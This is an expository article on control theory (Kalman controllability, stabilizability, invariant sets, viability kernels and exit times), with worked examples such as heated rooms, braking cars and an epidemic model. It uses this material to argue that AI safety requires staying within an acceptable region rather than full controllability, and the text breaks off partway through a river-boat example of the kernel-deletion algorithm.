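# Safe-set invariance and viability theory as weaker alternatives to full controllability

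## Steering a system and keeping it within limits

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies systems that change over time, such as cars, aircraft, chemical reactors and power grids, and how to influence them. Much of the theory concerns full controllability, which means that a controller can steer a system from any condition to any other in finite time. Viability theory and the study of invariant sets concern the more modest goal of keeping a system indefinitely within a range of conditions that people have declared tolerable.

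The difference matters in the debate over artificial intelligence. Some researchers, including the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, infer from the existence of uncontrollable states that nobody can control advanced AI. The reply is that safety requires less than full controllability, since a safe system only has to stay within acceptable limits.

### State, input, disturbance and trajectory

Kalman's 1960 paper *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, which introduced controllability, defines the state of a system as the smallest collection of numbers that one must know now to predict what the system will do later. For a car on a straight road, the state is its position and speed. Position alone is not enough, because a car at a given spot may be parked or moving at 100 km/h.

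The input is what the controller sets, whether the controller is a driver, a thermostat or a computer program. The disturbance is everything else that acts on the system.

Take a heated room. Its state is one number, the air temperature x in degrees Celsius. The input u is the output of the heater, measured in the degrees per hour it would add if no heat escaped, and this heater can deliver anything from 0 to 5. The disturbance d is the temperature outdoors. Suppose the room loses 0.2 degrees per hour for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors. Then

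x' = −0.2(x − d) + u

where x' is the rate at which the temperature changes. With 5 degrees outdoors and the heater at 3, gain and loss balance at 20 degrees, because 0.2 × 15 = 3. A room that starts at 10 degrees climbs towards that value along the curve x(t) = 20 − 10e^(−0.2t) and stands at 16.3 degrees after five hours. Such a path of states, which follows from a starting state, the inputs and the disturbances, is a trajectory.

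Control theorists write any system of this kind as x' = f(x, u). The state x may be a long list of numbers, and f gives its rate of change from the current state and the input u. When the disturbance d matters, they write x' = f(x, u, d).

Whether something counts as an input or a disturbance depends partly on how the modeller defines the system. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys designs in which a language model works as a slow supervisor, setting the goals and limits of a fast conventional controller that moves the machine. The paper's equation has the same parts as the one for the room, with a disturbance term that covers modelling errors and outside influences. It also treats the language model's mistakes as a disturbance, so the language model supplies both the controller's instructions and some of the errors the controller has to withstand.

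### Full controllability and Kalman's rank test

Kalman called a state controllable if some input brings the system from that state to zero, the desired resting point, in finite time, and he called a system completely controllable if every state is controllable. Gilbert (1963) quotes Kalman's definition in its now usual form, which requires that some input can take the system from any state to any other in finite time. The two forms are equivalent for the linear systems that Kalman studied. In these systems, the effect of the input adds to the motion the system would have made without it, so inputs that can cancel every offset from zero can also create every offset.

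A linear system has the form

x' = Ax + Bu

with n state variables. The matrix A describes how the state variables drive one another, and the matrix B how the inputs push on them. Kalman's test is to write these matrices side by side:

[B, AB, A²B, …, A^(n−1)B]

The system is fully controllable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its columns are independent (none is a combination of the others). Kalman proved this in 1960 for a single input. In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Kalman (1963) explained that with several inputs, the rank also gives the number of controllable state variables in suitable coordinates. One of his examples has four state variables, two inputs and a matrix of rank 2, so neither input can influence two of the four dimensions.

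The inputs push the state directly along the columns of B. The system's own motion then carries that push along the columns of AB, then those of A²B, and so on. Once one of these products adds no new direction, no later one will, so the list can stop after n terms.

A car on a straight road shows how one input can control two variables. Let p be its position, v its velocity and u the acceleration the driver commands, so that p' = v and v' = u. The input directly changes only velocity, which gives B = (0, 1). Velocity changes position, which gives AB = (1, 0). These two columns are independent, so the matrix [B AB] has rank 2 and the driver can bring the car to any position at any velocity.

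Kalman's own example of failure is a pair of identical systems that share one input. Two identical heated rooms on a single valve behave in the same way. Each loses heat at the rate of 0.2 and each receives the same u, so B = (1, 1) and AB = (−0.2, −0.2). The second column is a multiple of the first, and the rank is 1 where full controllability needs 2. Subtracting one room's equation from the other's shows what has gone wrong. The heater and the outdoor temperature both cancel, and the difference between the rooms obeys

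(x₁ − x₂)' = −0.2(x₁ − x₂)

whatever anyone does with the valve. If the rooms start 4 degrees apart, they are 1.5 degrees apart after five hours. If they start equal, no setting will ever bring one to 22 degrees and the other to 18. Splitting the heat unevenly between them does not cure this, because some weighted difference of the two temperatures then escapes the valve instead.

The test shows whether any part of the system is cut off from the inputs. Under Kalman's 1963 definition, a system is completely controllable if no choice of coordinates splits off a group of variables that neither the inputs nor the remaining variables affect. According to IEEE's *Controllability*, variables that no input can influence fundamentally limit the performance a designer can achieve.

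The rank test assumes that the controller may use inputs of any size and either sign. The textbook section *Classical controllability* gives a simple counterexample, a system with x' = u in which u must lie between 0 and 1. Its rank is 1, as full controllability requires, yet the state can never decrease, so no input takes it from 1 to 0. The heated room also passes the rank test, but when it is 5 degrees outdoors, the heater cannot warm the room above 30 degrees or cool it below 5. Such limits are normal because, as Berrahmoune observes, all real actuators have a maximum strength and a maximum speed of response.

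The effect of limited inputs is well understood for linear systems. *On the General Theory of Control Systems* already contains the main result for an input between −1 and 1. In directions where the system runs away without input, only a bounded set of states can still be steered to zero. Suppose a chemical reactor heats itself according to x' = 0.2x + u, where x is the number of degrees above the intended temperature. At 4 degrees above, the reaction adds 0.8 degrees per hour and full cooling removes 1, so the temperature falls. At 6 degrees above, the reaction adds 1.2, so the temperature rises even under full cooling. The cut-off is 5 degrees. *Controllability of generalised dynamical systems with constrained control* gives the general rule for steering every state to zero with inputs of limited size. The controllability matrix must have full rank, and no eigenvalue of A may have a positive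 real part. The eigenvalues determine how fast each component of the motion, or mode, grows or decays, and a positive real part means growth.

Controllability can depend on the timing of inputs as well as their strength. Kalman showed that a controllable system may stop being controllable when the controller can change its input only at fixed intervals. In one of his examples, the system has two natural oscillations, one twice as fast as the other. If the controller holds each input constant for exactly one full swing of the slower oscillation, the input's effects on both oscillations cancel out by the time the controller can change it again.

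### Stabilizability

Many engineering tasks do not require a system to reach every state. An autopilot has to bring the aircraft back to level flight after a gust, but it does not have to produce every combination of pitch, roll and speed. A system is stabilizable if some feedback, meaning a rule that sets the input from the current state, brings it to rest at a chosen point. Peet notes in *Stabilizability and Eigenvalue Assignment* that a stabilizable system need only approach zero over time, whereas a controllable one can be brought to zero by a definite time.

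For linear systems there is an exact criterion. Choose coordinates that separate the part of the state within reach of the inputs, x₁, from the part beyond their reach, x₂:

x₁' = A₁₁x₁ + A₁₂x₂ + B₁u
x₂' = A₂₂x₂

The input does not appear in the lower equation, so x₂(t) = e^(A₂₂t)x₂(0) whatever the controller does. The system can come to rest only if x₂ decays to zero by itself, which happens when every eigenvalue of A₂₂ has a negative real part. Peet notes that this condition is sufficient as well as necessary.

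Two rooms heated through one valve can be stabilized at a chosen temperature even though the pair fails Kalman's test for controllability. The valve controls their average temperature, and the difference between them fades on its own. Two identical self-heating reactors on one cooling line can't be stabilized. The difference between their temperatures obeys the same kind of equation with the sign reversed, so a one-degree gap doubles about every three and a half hours, and adjusting the coolant doesn't affect it. Kalman's rank is 1 in both cases. It shows that the input can't control part of the system, but not whether that part is harmless.

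Full controllability lets a designer choose how fast every disturbance dies away. The eigenvalues of a linear system determine these rates, and *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (Kalman, 1968) lists among the main theorems of the field that feedback can give the system any desired set of eigenvalues if and only if it is completely controllable. If a system is stabilizable but not controllable, the plant fixes some of the rates. The temperature difference between the rooms, for example, shrinks by about 18 per cent an hour whatever the thermostat does.

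The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback Control Systems* (2010) introduce stabilizability as one of the weaker conditions that engineers often have to make do with. They pair it with a condition on the measurements, which must reveal every unstable mode. A system that meets both conditions may still contain motions that the engineer does not know about and cannot influence, but those motions are at least stable.

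### The acceptable region and failure

Controllability and stabilizability are about where a system can go. To specify what it must avoid, people have to choose an acceptable region, written K, because the system's equations do not determine one. K is the set of states they consider tolerable, and every state outside it counts as failure. For the heated room, K might run from 18 to 24 degrees. For a car, it might be every combination of position and speed in which the car is on the road and touching nothing.

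The roboticist Fernández Fisac uses the same division in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture on robots that learn. He calls a system safety-critical if it has possible outcomes that people deem unacceptable, typically because of injury, death or severe material damage, and he groups the unacceptable states into a failure set. He takes a safety guarantee to mean that if the system starts in a permitted state and the disturbances stay within a stated range, the state never enters the failure set.

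Such a statement holds only for a given range of disturbances. At 18 degrees, the room with the 5-degree heater loses exactly 5 degrees per hour when it is −7 outdoors. The thermostat can therefore keep the room in K as long as the outdoor temperature stays between −7 and 24. On a colder night, the room falls below 18 degrees even if the controller makes no mistake. The range is much harder to state when the disturbances include other people's behavior. Fernández Fisac's cases include a Google self-driving car that in 2016 steered into a bus that did not stop. He concludes that safety breaks down when people's behavior does not match the system's assumptions, or the system does not behave as people assume.

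Reaching a target and staying within limits differ in logical form. To reach a target, the trajectory has to be there at one moment, and its path before and afterwards is unrestricted. To stay within limits, it must be in K at every moment from the start, but it can follow any path within K and need not reach any particular state.

Suppose the car is moving at 10 metres per second, its brakes and engine can change its speed by at most 5 metres per second every second, and the driver wants to bring it to rest at its current position. The car passes Kalman's test, and it remains controllable with limited acceleration because neither of its eigenvalues is positive. The driver can brake for two seconds, stop 10 metres further on, and then reverse to the target. If there is a wall 5 metres ahead, the car hits it during this manoeuvre, although the matrices A and B are the same. Steering to a target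 while staying within limits therefore has its own conditions. *Null Controllability of Discrete-time Linear Systems with Input and State Constraints* derives them for linear systems that move in separate time steps, and Kalman's classical condition is the special case without limits.

When the driver sees the wall, the car is on the road and touching nothing, so its state lies in K. But it will crash, because stopping takes 10 metres and only 5 remain. Fernández Fisac calls such states unsafe, as distinct from failed, because failure has not happened yet but no input can now prevent it. A controller that waits until the state reaches the edge of K may therefore act too late. It has to keep the state within what is known in viability theory as the viability kernel, the set of states from which it can avoid failure forever.

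## Does safety require full controllability?

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) cites control theory, among other fields, as evidence that nobody can fully control advanced AI. Yampolskiy argues that a problem is unsolvable if solving it requires solving another problem that has been proved unsolvable, so proofs that some systems have unreachable states count against AI control.

For that reasoning to apply to safety, safety has to require full controllability. The reply denies that it does:

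1. No human input can bring an advanced AI system into some of its possible states.
2. Safety means that the system stays in the acceptable region K.
3. A system can stay in K even if its inputs cannot bring it into every state.

Therefore the existence of unreachable states does not show that safety is impossible.

In the reply, premise 1 is assumed for the sake of argument. Uncontrollable systems exist, such as two heated rooms on one valve, but whether an AI system is one of them is a separate question. Premise 2 is close to a definition that Yampolskiy himself has used. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines a system as safe if it avoids leaving the subset of states that it desires. For humanity, that subset is K. Some critics think safety should mean more than this, but they would need a different argument from the one about unreachable states. Premise 3 is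 a mathematical claim that a single example is enough to establish.

The argument removes one reason for thinking that safety is impossible, but it does not show that anyone can keep a particular AI system in K. That would require describing the system's states, defining K, and showing that the available inputs are enough to keep the system in K from its current state. The argument also leaves open Yampolskiy's broader question of how humanity can remain in control as well as safe.

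An unreachable state can even be desirable. A microwave oven has a switch that cuts the power when the door opens, so no button can bring the oven into the state "door open, power on". Its designers deliberately made it uncontrollable in that respect. If a system is fully controllable, some input can take it from K to any given state outside K, including the worst ones. A system that no input can bring into a harmful state therefore cannot be fully controllable. Brcic and Yampolskiy make the related point that control is not sufficient for safety, because people often make unsafe choices themselves.

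### Safe and unsafe systems on both sides of Kalman's test

Controllability and safety can occur in all four combinations:

| System | Passes Kalman's test? | K | States from which inputs can keep the system in K |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁' = −x₁, x₂' = u | No | x₁ and x₂ both between −1 and 1 | All of K |
| x₁' = x₁, x₂' = u | No | x₁ and x₂ both between −1 and 1 | Only those with x₁ = 0 |
| x' = x + u, with u between −1 and 1 | Yes | x between −2 and 2 | Only those between −1 and 1 |
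| x' = u | Yes | x between −1 and 1 | All of K |

When x₁' = −x₁ and x₂' = u, the input affects only x₂. Here B = (0, 1) and AB = (0, 0), so the controllability matrix [B AB] has rank 1, but full controllability requires rank 2. No input can raise x₁ from 0.5 to 0.9, although both values are safe. But if u = 0, x₁ shrinks towards zero and x₂ stays constant, so a trajectory that starts in the safe box never leaves it. The controller can still cause a failure by holding u at 1, which makes x₂ rise out of the box within two time units.

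The two heated rooms are safe for the same reason. Suppose K is the set of states in which both rooms are between 18 and 24 degrees, and the rooms start at 19 and 23. With 5 degrees outdoors, a heater setting of 3.2 holds their average at 21 while the difference between them shrinks, and after five hours they are at 20.3 and 21.7. Holding the average constant works from every starting state in K and only takes settings between 2.6 and 3.8.

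Changing one sign, so that x₁' = x₁, makes the system unsafe. From x₁ = 0.01, the state leaves the box after ln 100, or about 4.6 time units, for any control u. From x₁ = 0.001, it leaves after about 6.9. Only states with x₁ exactly zero can stay in the box, and they form a line across it, so even a slight disturbance to x₁ leads to failure. B and AB are the same as before, so Kalman's test gives the same result for both systems.

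The two self-heating reactors on one cooling line have this problem. A one-degree gap between their temperatures grows to ten degrees in 11.5 hours. If K allows each reactor to be at most 5 degrees from its intended temperature, then after 11.5 hours at least one reactor must be outside K, however the operator sets the coolant.

The system x' = x + u passes Kalman's test, but its input is limited to values between −1 and 1. From x = 1.1, the best the controller can do is to hold u at −1. The distance between x and 1 then grows in proportion to itself, which gives

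x(t) = 1 + 0.1e^t

and x reaches 2 when e^t = 10, after ln 10 or about 2.3 time units. Every other input gets it there sooner. Between −1 and 1 the controller can keep x wherever it is. Yao (2026), in *Invariance Entropy in the Dust*, uses this system as an example and gives the input that does so, which is u = −x.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Value Functions* that once a trajectory leaves the viability kernel, it fails within finite time. That time can be long. With the best input, a trajectory that starts at x = 1.001 takes 6.9 time units to reach 2 and stays below 1.1 for the first two-thirds of that time.

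Passing Kalman's test does not help here because the input is limited. In *Uniqueness of Control Sets for Perturbations of Linear Systems*, Colonius and Spadini consider linear systems that pass the test but have limited inputs. Each has a single largest region, its control set, within which inputs can steer from any state to any other, or at least arbitrarily close to it. This region is bounded exactly when no eigenvalue of A has a real part of zero. For x' = x + u, it runs from −1 to 1. The car on a straight road has only zero eigenvalues, so its region is unbounded.

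The same limitation appears in more complicated systems. *Saturated feedback stabilizability to trajectories for the Schlögl parabolic equation* (2021) concerns a type of equation that describes diffusion and heat flow. Unlimited inputs can stabilize the system from every starting state, but if it is unstable without input, inputs with a fixed maximum strength cannot, however high the maximum.

A controllable system with unlimited inputs can still be unsafe, because the chosen safe set K may be one that the system cannot stay in for long. For example, suppose a car is on a one-way road 10 kilometres long with a minimum speed of 60 km/h, and K is the set of states in which the car is on the road and obeying the minimum. The car passes Kalman's test, and its engine and brakes can be arbitrarily strong. But from any starting state in K, it will either drop below the minimum speed or run off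 the end of the road within ten minutes, so it cannot stay in K forever.

Controllability does guarantee that some region is viable. According to *Invariance Pressure for Control Systems* (2017), if a linear system with limited inputs passes Kalman's test and no eigenvalue of A has a real part of zero, inputs can keep the system forever in some bounded region that has thickness in every direction. But the system's equations determine where that region is and how large it can be. For x' = x + u with |u| ≤ 1, the region can't extend beyond −1 and 1, so no input can keep the system within bounds if it starts at 1.5.

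### Steering without leaving K

Controllability implies viability if the steering must stay inside K. Suppose K contains at least two states, and for any two states in K, some input takes the system from one to the other in finite time without leaving K. Then K is viable.

To prove this, take any starting state x in K and any other state y in K. Some input takes the system from x to y in time T₁ without leaving K, and another takes it back in time T₂, also without leaving K. The system's equations do not change over time, so repeating these inputs repeats the round trip. Each round trip takes the same positive time, T₁ + T₂, so repeating it indefinitely keeps the system in K forever.

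For example, an aircraft in a holding pattern has no state of rest because it cannot stop in mid-air, but it can stay in its assigned airspace by flying the same loop until its fuel runs out. The proof assumes that the system can return to the state it started from. If the fuel level is one of the state variables, the aircraft never does. Disturbances can also break the loop, since the same inputs may then lead to a different state the second time.

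The proof also works if inputs can only bring the system arbitrarily close to a target. The controller steers alternately towards two states in K that are a distance D apart, getting within D/4 of the target each time. Each leg after the first then covers at least D/2. If the state's speed within K is bounded, each of these legs takes at least some fixed positive time, so the total time is again infinite.

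K needs at least two states because the condition holds trivially when K has only one. If x' = 1 and K contains only the value 0, there is no other state to steer to, but the system leaves K at once. The formal definition of a control set avoids this by requiring viability separately. In *Supports of Invariant Measures for Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes*, Benaïm, Colonius and Lettau (2016) require that some input can keep the system in the set forever, and that inputs can steer the system from each state in the set arbitrarily close to every other.

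The converse of the theorem is false, because a system may be able to stay in K without being able to move around in it. The heated rooms already show this, and Benaïm and colleagues give an example with only one variable:

x' = x(1 − x)v, with v between −1 and 1

Here v is the input. At x = 0 and x = 1 the right-hand side is zero for every v, so the system stays there. A trajectory that starts between 0 and 1 can never cross either value, so every input keeps the system in that range. This is more than viability requires, but no input can take the system from 0 to 0.5.

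The theorem depends on the words "without leaving K". In *Controllability Properties in Safe Regions*, Colonius studies steering under this restriction. He treats everything outside the safe region as a hole through which the system may disappear, and finds that the regions in which states can be steered to one another are generally smaller than if the system could leave and return. In one of his examples, the state moves around a circle, and inputs can bring it from any point to any other. The safe region covers half the circle. Within it, states can be steered to one another only in a part that extends to one edge. To get from there to the rest of the safe region, the state has to pass through the unsafe half.

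Viability also follows from recoverability, which is a much weaker condition than mutual steering. Recoverability holds if K contains one resting point that the controller can reach from every state in K without leaving K. For example, a car is recoverable if it can always pull over and stop on the hard shoulder, even if it could not then get back to where it was. Massiani and colleagues note that many designers of predictive controllers assume that inputs can steer the system to a nearby resting point, and that this assumption implies viability.

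### In what sense staying in K is weaker

Viability, the ability to stay in K, is a weaker requirement than the ability to steer freely within K. But viability and full controllability in Kalman's sense do not imply each other. The box with x₁' = −x₁ is viable although the system fails Kalman's test, and the road with a minimum speed is not viable although the car passes the test. Proving whether an AI system is controllable would therefore not establish whether it is safe.

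Viability is weaker than full controllability in that people may have to give up choosing where within K the system goes. It does not lower the standard of safety, since it requires that the system never leave K. Yampolskiy writes that there is no such thing as partial safety where humanity's existence is at stake, and viability is not partial in that sense.

### Whether the unsteerable part drifts outwards

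The two systems with a box for K differ only in how x₁ evolves without control. This suggests a general test. Let r stand for the variables that no input affects, directly or through other variables. From a given start, r can follow only one path. *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* defines viability as having at least one trajectory that stays in K, and invariance as having all trajectories stay in K. The two are the same when each state has only one possible trajectory. If r reaches a value that no state in K has, the system will leave K whatever the controller does. Otherwise, safety depends on whether the inputs are strong enough to keep the other variables within limits.

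Drifting outwards is not the same as being unstable. Suppose r consists of two variables with

r₁' = −r₁ + 10r₂
r₂' = −r₂

and K requires both to be between −1 and 1. Both eigenvalues are −1, so every trajectory ends up at zero, and the system counts as stabilizable. But from r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1, r₁ follows the curve 10te^(−t). It passes 1 after about 0.11 time units and climbs to 3.7 before it falls back. A stable linear system always has some ellipse around zero that its trajectories never leave, but people choose K according to what they can tolerate, and K need not have that shape.

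Sometimes a change that nobody can reverse makes a system safer. *Optimal Control of a SIR Epidemic With ICU Constraints and Target Objectives* (2021) applies viability theory to an epidemic in which the number of patients must not exceed the capacity of intensive care. In the standard model, people go from susceptible to infected to recovered. The infected share i of the population changes according to

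i' = (βs − γ)i

where s is the susceptible share, γ is the rate of recovery and β is the rate of transmission, which the authorities can lower. They have no way of raising s, so the system is not fully controllable. Suppose γ is 0.1 per day and the strictest measures bring β down to 0.15. If intensive care is full when s is 0.9, infections still grow by about 3.5 per cent a day and the limit breaks. Once s is below two-thirds, the same measures are enough to stop the growth, and they remain enough because s can only fall.

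If the inputs can control the part that drifts outwards, the controller can hold it back, but it needs information to do so. For x' = x + u, Yao derives how many different input plans are needed to keep every starting state between −1 and 1, or arbitrarily close to that range, for a time T. This number grows like e^T, or about 1.44 bits of information per time unit, because any error in the controller's knowledge of x grows at the same rate. Nothing grows in Yao's main example, but it still needs one bit per time unit if the system has to stay exactly within an infinitely thin region. With any fixed tolerance, however small, one finite message at the start is enough.

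A list of states that people cannot bring about therefore does not settle whether an AI system is safe. Showing that safety is impossible requires showing either that a part of the system beyond human influence will leave the safe set K, or that the available inputs are too weak or too poorly informed to keep the rest in K. Showing that a particular system is safe requires ruling out both possibilities for that system.

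## Viability theory and the states from which safety can still be kept

With viability theory, one can determine whether some input can keep a system in K forever by checking the directions in which the system can move at the edge of K. This removes the need to try every input from every state and follow each trajectory forever.

The check predates viability theory. *On a generalization of the Nagumo–Brezis theorem* (Eftekharinasab and Horidko, 2024) traces the problem to work by Bouligand in 1932 and credits Nagumo (1942) with the first necessary and sufficient condition. Bony and Brezis each rediscovered it around 1970. Jean-Pierre Aubin later made it the basis of viability theory, which also covers systems with inputs.

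### Nagumo's theorem

Suppose first that no input is left to choose, so x' = f(x). The heated room is such a system when the heater setting is constant. With 5 degrees outdoors and the heater at 3, the temperature rises by 0.4 degrees per hour at 18 and falls by 0.8 at 24, so it cannot leave the range from 18 to 24. With the heater at 2, the temperature falls by 0.6 degrees per hour at 18, so it leaves K there.

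When there are several state variables, "not pointing out of K" needs a definition. Aubin and Cellina (1982), in *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*, take a state x in K, a direction v and a short step of length h, and look at the ratio

distance(x + hv, K) / h

The direction v is tangent to K at x if this ratio comes arbitrarily close to zero as h shrinks to zero. A short step in that direction either stays in K or misses it by a distance that is negligible compared with the step. In the interior of K, every direction is tangent. On a straight edge, half of the directions are tangent, and at the corner of a square, only a quarter are. If K is a disc of radius 1, a step of length h from a point on the rim, along the line that touches the disc there, misses the disc by about h²/2. The ratio is about h/2, which shrinks to zero, so this direction is also tangent.

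Nagumo's theorem applies if K is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, and f is continuous. Then at least one trajectory from every state in K stays in K for some time if and only if f(x) is tangent to K at every x in K. If f is also bounded, that trajectory stays in K forever. Without a bound, it may reach infinity in finite time. For example, the solution of x' = x² from x = 1 is 1/(1 − t), which never becomes negative but reaches infinity at t = 1. *A generalization of Peano's existence theorem and flow invariance* (Crandall, 1972) proves from the same condition on distances that a trajectory staying in the set exists.

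The words "at least one trajectory" are necessary because a continuous f can allow several trajectories from the same state. If x' = 3|x|^(2/3) and K is the set of all x ≤ 0, the velocity at 0 is zero, which satisfies the tangent condition. One trajectory from 0 stays at 0, but x = t³ solves the same equation and leaves K immediately. If f is Lipschitz, meaning that its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in x, each state has only one trajectory, so the tangent condition makes K invariant.

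### Differential inclusions and the viability theorem

A controller can usually choose between several velocities. A differential inclusion

x' ∈ F(x)

lists all of them. For a control system, F(x) contains the velocity f(x, u) for every permitted input u. The input itself no longer appears. When the heated room is at 18 degrees and it is 5 degrees outdoors, F(18) runs from −2.6 to 2.4 degrees per hour, depending on the heater. At 24 degrees, F(24) runs from −3.8 to 1.2.

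Aubin and Cellina also wanted to describe economies and biological populations, where there may be no one in control and nobody knows the exact laws of motion. *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (Aubin, 1982) contrasts viability theory with optimal control, which looks for the trajectory that minimizes a cost function. Optimal control requires a decision maker, information about the future and a choice made once and for all at the start. Viability theory only selects trajectories that satisfy the constraints at each moment.

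For such systems, Nagumo's condition becomes weaker. By the viability theorem, every state in K has a trajectory that stays in K forever if and only if, at every x in K, F(x) contains at least one direction tangent to K. The room meets this condition at 18 degrees because F(18) includes zero and positive velocities, and at 24 degrees because F(24) includes zero and negative velocities.

The theorem has four assumptions:

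- K is closed.
- F(x) is never empty, and it is closed, bounded and convex, so that it contains every average of two velocities in it.
- F is upper semicontinuous, which means that a tiny change of state cannot suddenly add velocities far from those already available.
- F is bounded over K as a whole. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1993), in *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hoelderian Case*, need only a weaker version, in which velocities grow at most in proportion to the state.

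Convexity fails if the heater can only be on or off. At 20 degrees the temperature then either falls by 3 degrees per hour or rises by 2, so neither setting holds the room at exactly 20. But a thermostat that runs the heater 60 per cent of the time, in short enough bursts, keeps the room as close to 20 as desired. Aubin and Cellina give the general result, the Filippov–Ważewski relaxation theorem, which states that if F is Lipschitz, the real trajectories come arbitrarily close to every trajectory that averaged velocities would allow. Without convexity, staying safe therefore requires a small margin at the edge of K.

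If K is also convex and bounded, the same assumptions imply that it must contain a resting point, a state at which some input holds the system still. The aircraft in a holding pattern has no resting point, yet it can stay in its airspace while its fuel lasts. The theorem does not apply to the aircraft because its K is not convex. K includes flying north at 200 km/h and flying south at 200 km/h, but not their average, which is standing still in mid-air.

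### The regulation map

The regulation map gives, for each state of a viable set, the inputs that produce a tangent velocity. For the room between 18 and 24 degrees, these are all heater settings from 0 to 5 when the temperature is strictly between those limits. At 18 degrees, only settings of at least 2.6 qualify, and at 24 degrees, only settings of at most 3.8. Under the viability theorem's assumptions, Aubin and Cellina show that every state in K has a trajectory whose input belongs to this map at almost every moment.

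Aubin concludes from this that in the interior of a viable set, a controller can keep its current input, and has to act only when the state reaches the boundary with an outward velocity. If the room is at 21 degrees and the heater is left at full power, nothing needs to change for two hours. The room then reaches 24 degrees, and the controller must cut the heater to 3.8 or less. Aubin calls this moment a crisis, which can be resolved by finding a new input or by enlarging K, the set of acceptable states. In safety engineering, enlarging K means tolerating states that were previously counted as failures.

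Aubin also observes that regulation is more robust where the map contains more inputs. A controller with many inputs to choose from can make an error and still pick a suitable one, but where the map contains only one input, any error leads out of the set.

Aubin and Cellina use the regulation map to explain how prices could keep an economy within its resources, even though no consumer knows the overall state of the economy. The state is each consumer's consumption, K is the set of states whose total consumption is available, and prices are the input. They assume that no consumer ever spends more than they earn, so that the change in each consumer's purchases, valued at current prices, is never positive. If bread is at its limit and fuel is not, a price system in which only bread has a positive price prevents total bread consumption from rising. The economy then stays in K without anyone having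 to steer consumers to a particular pattern of consumption. Geometrically, the price vector points straight out of K, and the budget rule excludes any total movement in that direction.

### The viability kernel of a braking car

The chosen region K is often not viable. The viability kernel is its largest viable subset. This subset always exists, though it may be empty, because any union of viable sets is also viable. From each state in the union, the controller can use an input that keeps the system in a viable set containing that state.

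Suppose a car is s metres from a wall, approaches it at speed v, and can brake with a deceleration of at most a. K contains every state with s ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0, so the car may stop right at the wall but not hit it. K is not viable, because when s = 0 and v > 0, the distance shrinks at rate v whatever the driver does.

Braking at full strength takes a time of v/a, and the average speed during that time is v/2. The car therefore travels

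v²/(2a)

before it stops, and the viability kernel consists of the states in which s is at least this large. At 20 metres per second with a deceleration of 5 metres per second every second, the car needs four seconds and 40 metres. At 30 metres per second it needs 90 metres.

The tangent condition confirms that this set is viable. Let m = s − v²/(2a) be the spare distance. If the driver brakes with deceleration b, then

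m' = −v + vb/a

The spare distance stays constant under full braking, where b = a, and shrinks under any weaker braking. So when a moving car is on the boundary of the kernel, where m = 0, the regulation map contains only full braking. If m is positive, the driver may brake, coast or accelerate for the moment.

A car 30 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second is in K but outside the viability kernel, so it will crash. Even under full braking, it hits the wall after two seconds at 10 metres per second.

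Kalisiak and van de Panne, in *Approximate Safety Enforcement Using Computed Viability Envelopes*, use the example of a rocket that must land softly with limited thrust. They call the states on the boundary of its viability kernel "points of no return". If gravity accelerates the rocket downward at 10 metres per second squared and full thrust accelerates it upward at 15, the rocket can slow its fall at 5 metres per second squared, like the car. When falling at 20 metres per second, it must start full thrust by an altitude of 40 metres.

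Kalisiak and van de Panne built a program that lets a person steer such systems freely and intervenes when necessary. If it intervened only at the boundary of the kernel, its corrections would be severe, so it looks several time steps ahead and corrects more gently. In one test, users could steer a car at will but could not drive it off the track. For complicated systems, the program has only an approximate kernel. If the approximation leaves out some viable states, the program is too cautious. Including states that are not viable is more serious, because the program can then let the system enter one and it can no longer be kept safe.

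### Exit time

The exit time of a trajectory is the time at which it leaves K. Under the assumptions of the viability theorem, the longest exit time that any input can achieve is infinite from states in the viability kernel and finite from all other states in K.

For the braking car, the longest exit time jumps at the boundary of the kernel. At 20 metres per second, a car 39 metres from the wall can avoid hitting it for at most about 3.4 seconds. As the distance increases towards 40 metres, this time approaches four seconds, but at 40 metres it is infinite. For x' = x + u, with u between −1 and 1 and K the interval from −2 to 2, the longest exit time does not jump. From a state x just above 1, it is ln(1/(x − 1)), which grows without limit as x approaches 1.

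A long exit time therefore does not show that a state is safe. Suppose a foundation must spend at least 100 euros a year, its endowment w earns 5 per cent, and K requires w to be at least zero. With the lowest permitted spending,

w' = 0.05w − 100

so the viability kernel starts at 2,000 euros. A foundation with 1,900 euros can meet all its obligations for almost 60 years, but it is already certain to go bankrupt.

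The 2,000 euros are also the present value of spending 100 euros a year forever at 5 per cent interest. *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions* (Aubin and Frankowska, 1995) uses this connection to solve optimal control problems. It adds the remaining budget to the state variables and computes the viability kernel of the enlarged system. For each state, the smallest budget in the kernel is the lowest cost that any input can achieve from there.

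Designers of controllers that learn by maximizing a reward often subtract a penalty for failure, but such controllers usually discount the future, so distant failures carry little weight. At 5 per cent a year, a penalty 60 years away counts for only a twentieth of its nominal value. Massiani and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about the system, some finite penalty is large enough that a controller maximizing the penalized reward avoids failure from every state in the viability kernel. That controller is also the best safe controller for the original task. Any larger penalty also works, but it is often impossible to compute how large the penalty has to be.

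### Finding the kernel by deletion

Aubin introduced the viability kernel in 1985, and Frankowska, Quincampoix, Saint-Pierre and others developed algorithms that compute it. The basic method applies to systems that move in separate time steps:

1. Start with all the states in K.
2. Delete every state from which no input leads to a remaining state.
3. Repeat the second step with the states that are left, until there is nothing more to delete.

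Suppose a boat with a weak engine is on a river above a waterfall. K contains six positions in which the boat is afloat, and going over the waterfall counts as failure. In each time step, the boat moves as follows:

| Position | Possible next positions | Deleted in round |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | Harbour, open river | Never |
| Open river | Side channel, upper rapids | Never |
| Side channel | Open river | Never |
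| Upper rapids | Middle rapids | 3 |
| Middle rapids | Lower rapids | 2 |
| Lower rapids | Waterfall | 1 |

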